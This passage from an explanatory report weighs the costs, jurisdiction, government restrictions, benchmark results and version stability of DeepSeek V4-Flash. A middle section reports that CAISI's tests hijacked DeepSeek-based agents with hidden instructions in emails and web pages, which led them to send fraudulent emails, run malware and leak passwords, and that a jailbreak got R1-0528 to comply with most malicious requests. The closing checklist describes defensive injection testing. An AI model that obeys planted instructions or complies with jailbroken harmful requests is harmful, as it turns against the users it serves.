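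| Alternative to owning | Cost per session | Break-even sessions per day | Break-even tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta Labs, V4-Flash at a flat rate | $1.19 | 143 | 0.5 billion |
| Typical host, V4-Flash | 12.4¢ | 1,370 | 4.8 billion |
| Doubleword, V4-Flash in real time | 8.6¢ | 1,970 | 6.9 billion |
| DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash off-peak | 5.8¢ | 2,950 | 10.3 billion |

Two chips may not handle that much work. In the HiSparse tests, two B200 chips, which are faster than H200s, produced 600 tokens per second with standard software and 1,257 with the improved version. At those rates, they could produce enough output for about 1,040 or 2,170 sessions a day. The test requests differed from these agent sessions, so the comparison is rough. Even so, two H200s with standard software would probably never break even against a typical host, and they have no realistic chance of doing so against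 DeepSeek's off-peak price.

The result depends heavily on staff costs. A company that already has engineers running model servers might count only the $90 for the machine. It would then break even with a typical host at about 730 sessions, or 2.5 billion tokens a day. That is possible if demand is steady around the clock, but most offices have little work for the machine at night. A second machine as a backup would double the hardware cost.

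Jobs with little cached input break even at fewer tokens. Summarising a 10,000-token report in 2,000 tokens costs about 0.2 cents at a typical host, so $170 would pay for about 87,000 summaries, or about 1 billion tokens.

Renting chips by the hour avoids the purchase. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, two H200s cost $144 a day instead of $90, but a company can switch them off when it has no work. Hourly rental therefore suits a trial, which would cost $6 an hour. For most companies, the better reasons to run the model themselves are control over their data and which version of the model they use.

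### Where the text goes

DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad legal powers to access private companies' systems. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a notice in which the US Department of Homeland Security gave this as its main concern. It also said DeepSeek collects personal information when users open an account and may track their devices. The department warned that the data "could produce actionable intelligence on US persons".

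These concerns apply to DeepSeek's own service, which also stores results derived from customers' text in a disk cache, usually for a few hours to a few days. With another host, the same questions about storage and access apply to that company and the country where it keeps its servers.

### Which governments restrict DeepSeek

The US notice became public on 19 October 2026, although the order behind it dates from late July. Civilian agencies may not buy DeepSeek's products and must remove those they already use. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the order also covers third-party products developed using DeepSeek. According to Woollacott, it applies to agencies' contractors and subcontractors too.

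For those companies, moving V4-Flash to Azure or to their own machines doesn't solve the problem, because the order covers more than DeepSeek's servers. The phrase "developed using DeepSeek" might even cover software that a contractor wrote with the model's help. A company that sells to federal agencies needs legal advice before it starts a trial. The order doesn't apply to private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

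China's foreign ministry objected to the ban as an "overstretching of the concept of national security". The headline on Chan's article attributes this objection to DeepSeek, but the company had not responded to a request for comment.

Other governments acted in early 2025, mostly against the app or its use by officials. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government use. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April. Rules like these can change quickly, so companies should check the current rules in each country where they operate.

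### What the US government found when it tested V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it evaluated the preview of V4-Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the results, which do not cover V4-Flash.

CAISI ran the public weights on rented H200 and B200 chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings with reasoning set to maximum. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which makes it less likely that any model had trained on their questions.

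| Benchmark | V4-Pro preview | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

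To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Here, *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that model *i* solves task *j*, *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability and *δ<sub>j</sub>* is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

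CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's results had put it level with models two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek mostly chose different tests, and V4-Pro did worst on those that DeepSeek hadn't reported. V4-Flash later beat the V4-Pro preview by six points on the Intelligence Index, so CAISI's results probably understate what V4-Flash can do as an agent.

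CAISI compared the cost of running V4-Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and token prices. It counted only tasks that both models solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. These figures use V4-Pro's list prices, without the 75% discount that DeepSeek later made permanent. With the discount, V4-Pro would have been cheaper on all seven, by 65% even on its worst benchmark.

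### Older tests of security and censorship

CAISI's published V4 results don't cover malicious instructions or political censorship. Its last figures on both are from September 2025 and are for much older models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares these models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

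In one set of tests, CAISI tried to hijack agents with instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. An attacker could hide such instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

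CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

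DeepSeek has retrained its models several times since then, so V4-Flash may do better or worse. The old results are a reason to test it, but they don't show how often it fails.

In its September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as safer when combined with a separate risk-control system. That system is not part of the weights. DeepSeek now offers a similar optional check of input and output in its API, and tells customers with public services to switch it on. Anyone who runs V4-Flash elsewhere has to supply their own filter.

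### How far to trust the evaluations

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American AI. In the 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That is a reason to read the headline claims carefully. For example, "12 times more likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%, which would call for very different precautions.

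The 2026 study is harder to dismiss as politics. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. It also found that V4-Pro was cheaper on most tests, whereas in 2025 it had found an American model that did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. The study's main weakness is that outsiders can't repeat the private tests, on which V4-Pro did much worse than the leading models.

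### Why a tested workflow may need a fixed version

In September, DeepSeek gave customers four days' notice that it would move all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek told them in an email, reproduced in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026), that V4.1-Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics".

DeepSeek's own benchmarks don't fully support that. V4.1-Flash solved more software problems than V4-Pro on DeepSWE (74.2% against 62.7%) but scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam without tools (36.8% against 42.7%). A customer who relied on V4-Pro's knowledge could have received worse answers under the same model name.

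DeepSeek withdrew the plan before it took effect, "in response to user demand", and kept V4-Pro at its existing prices. The switch would have cut prices by 77% for new input and 70% for output, so some customers evidently valued a stable model more than the discount. DeepSeek has not said how long V4-Pro will remain available.

DeepSeek did not exempt V4-Flash customers from model changes. A program that has requested deepseek-v4-flash since April received the April preview first, V4-Flash from 31 July and V4.1-Flash from 10 September. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, so the old name presumably points to that version now, which would make four models under one name in less than six months. Even an improvement can break a workflow, for example if another program needs answers in a particular format.

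A company that runs its own copy can avoid this. vLLM lists the September and October weights of V4.1-Flash as separate downloads that work with the same command. It defaults to the October version, so anyone who wants the earlier one has to name it.

### What changes with another host

Using another host keeps customers' text away from DeepSeek and means they no longer depend on DeepSeek's peak hours, but they then depend on the new host's timetable for replacing models instead of DeepSeek's. Hosts can also introduce faults, such as wrong settings or weights rounded to fewer bits. Switching again is fairly easy because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer often has to change only the address, the key and the model name.

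The model's own weaknesses stay in the weights, including invented facts, any tendency to obey planted instructions, and any political slant from training. Homeland Security also worries that the models could contain malware or other vulnerabilities. A company can reduce the risk of malicious code by downloading weights in a format that stores only numbers and by using serving software from a trusted source. Neither step would reveal whether a model had learned to behave badly in rare situations. The best protection is to limit what the model can do, for example by giving an agent access to only one folder and requiring a person's approval for payments.

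### A first trial

1. Check contracts and local rules first, especially for any work connected with the US government. Use invented or public data until someone has approved the host.

2. Ask the host for the exact version, the retirement date, the maximum output, the price of cached input and how long it keeps customers' text.

3. Test whether the host runs the model correctly. V4-Flash should get about 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond at maximum effort. Chance alone can move the score by about four points either way, so a result well below 86% suggests a fault. At $0.28 per million output tokens, the test costs roughly a dollar.

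4. Run real tasks at more than one effort setting. When Willison asked V4-Flash to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the default setting produced a mangled bicycle, and high effort produced a much better picture.

5. Plant harmless instructions in the emails, documents or web pages that the agent will read, such as an order to write to a test address. Count how often it obeys, and use accounts that contain nothing valuable.

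6. If the public will use the service, ask about sensitive political topics in every language it supports, and test the filter that will sit around the model.

7. Save the tasks and the results. Run them again whenever the host announces a new version, and on a regular schedule in case it doesn't announce one.
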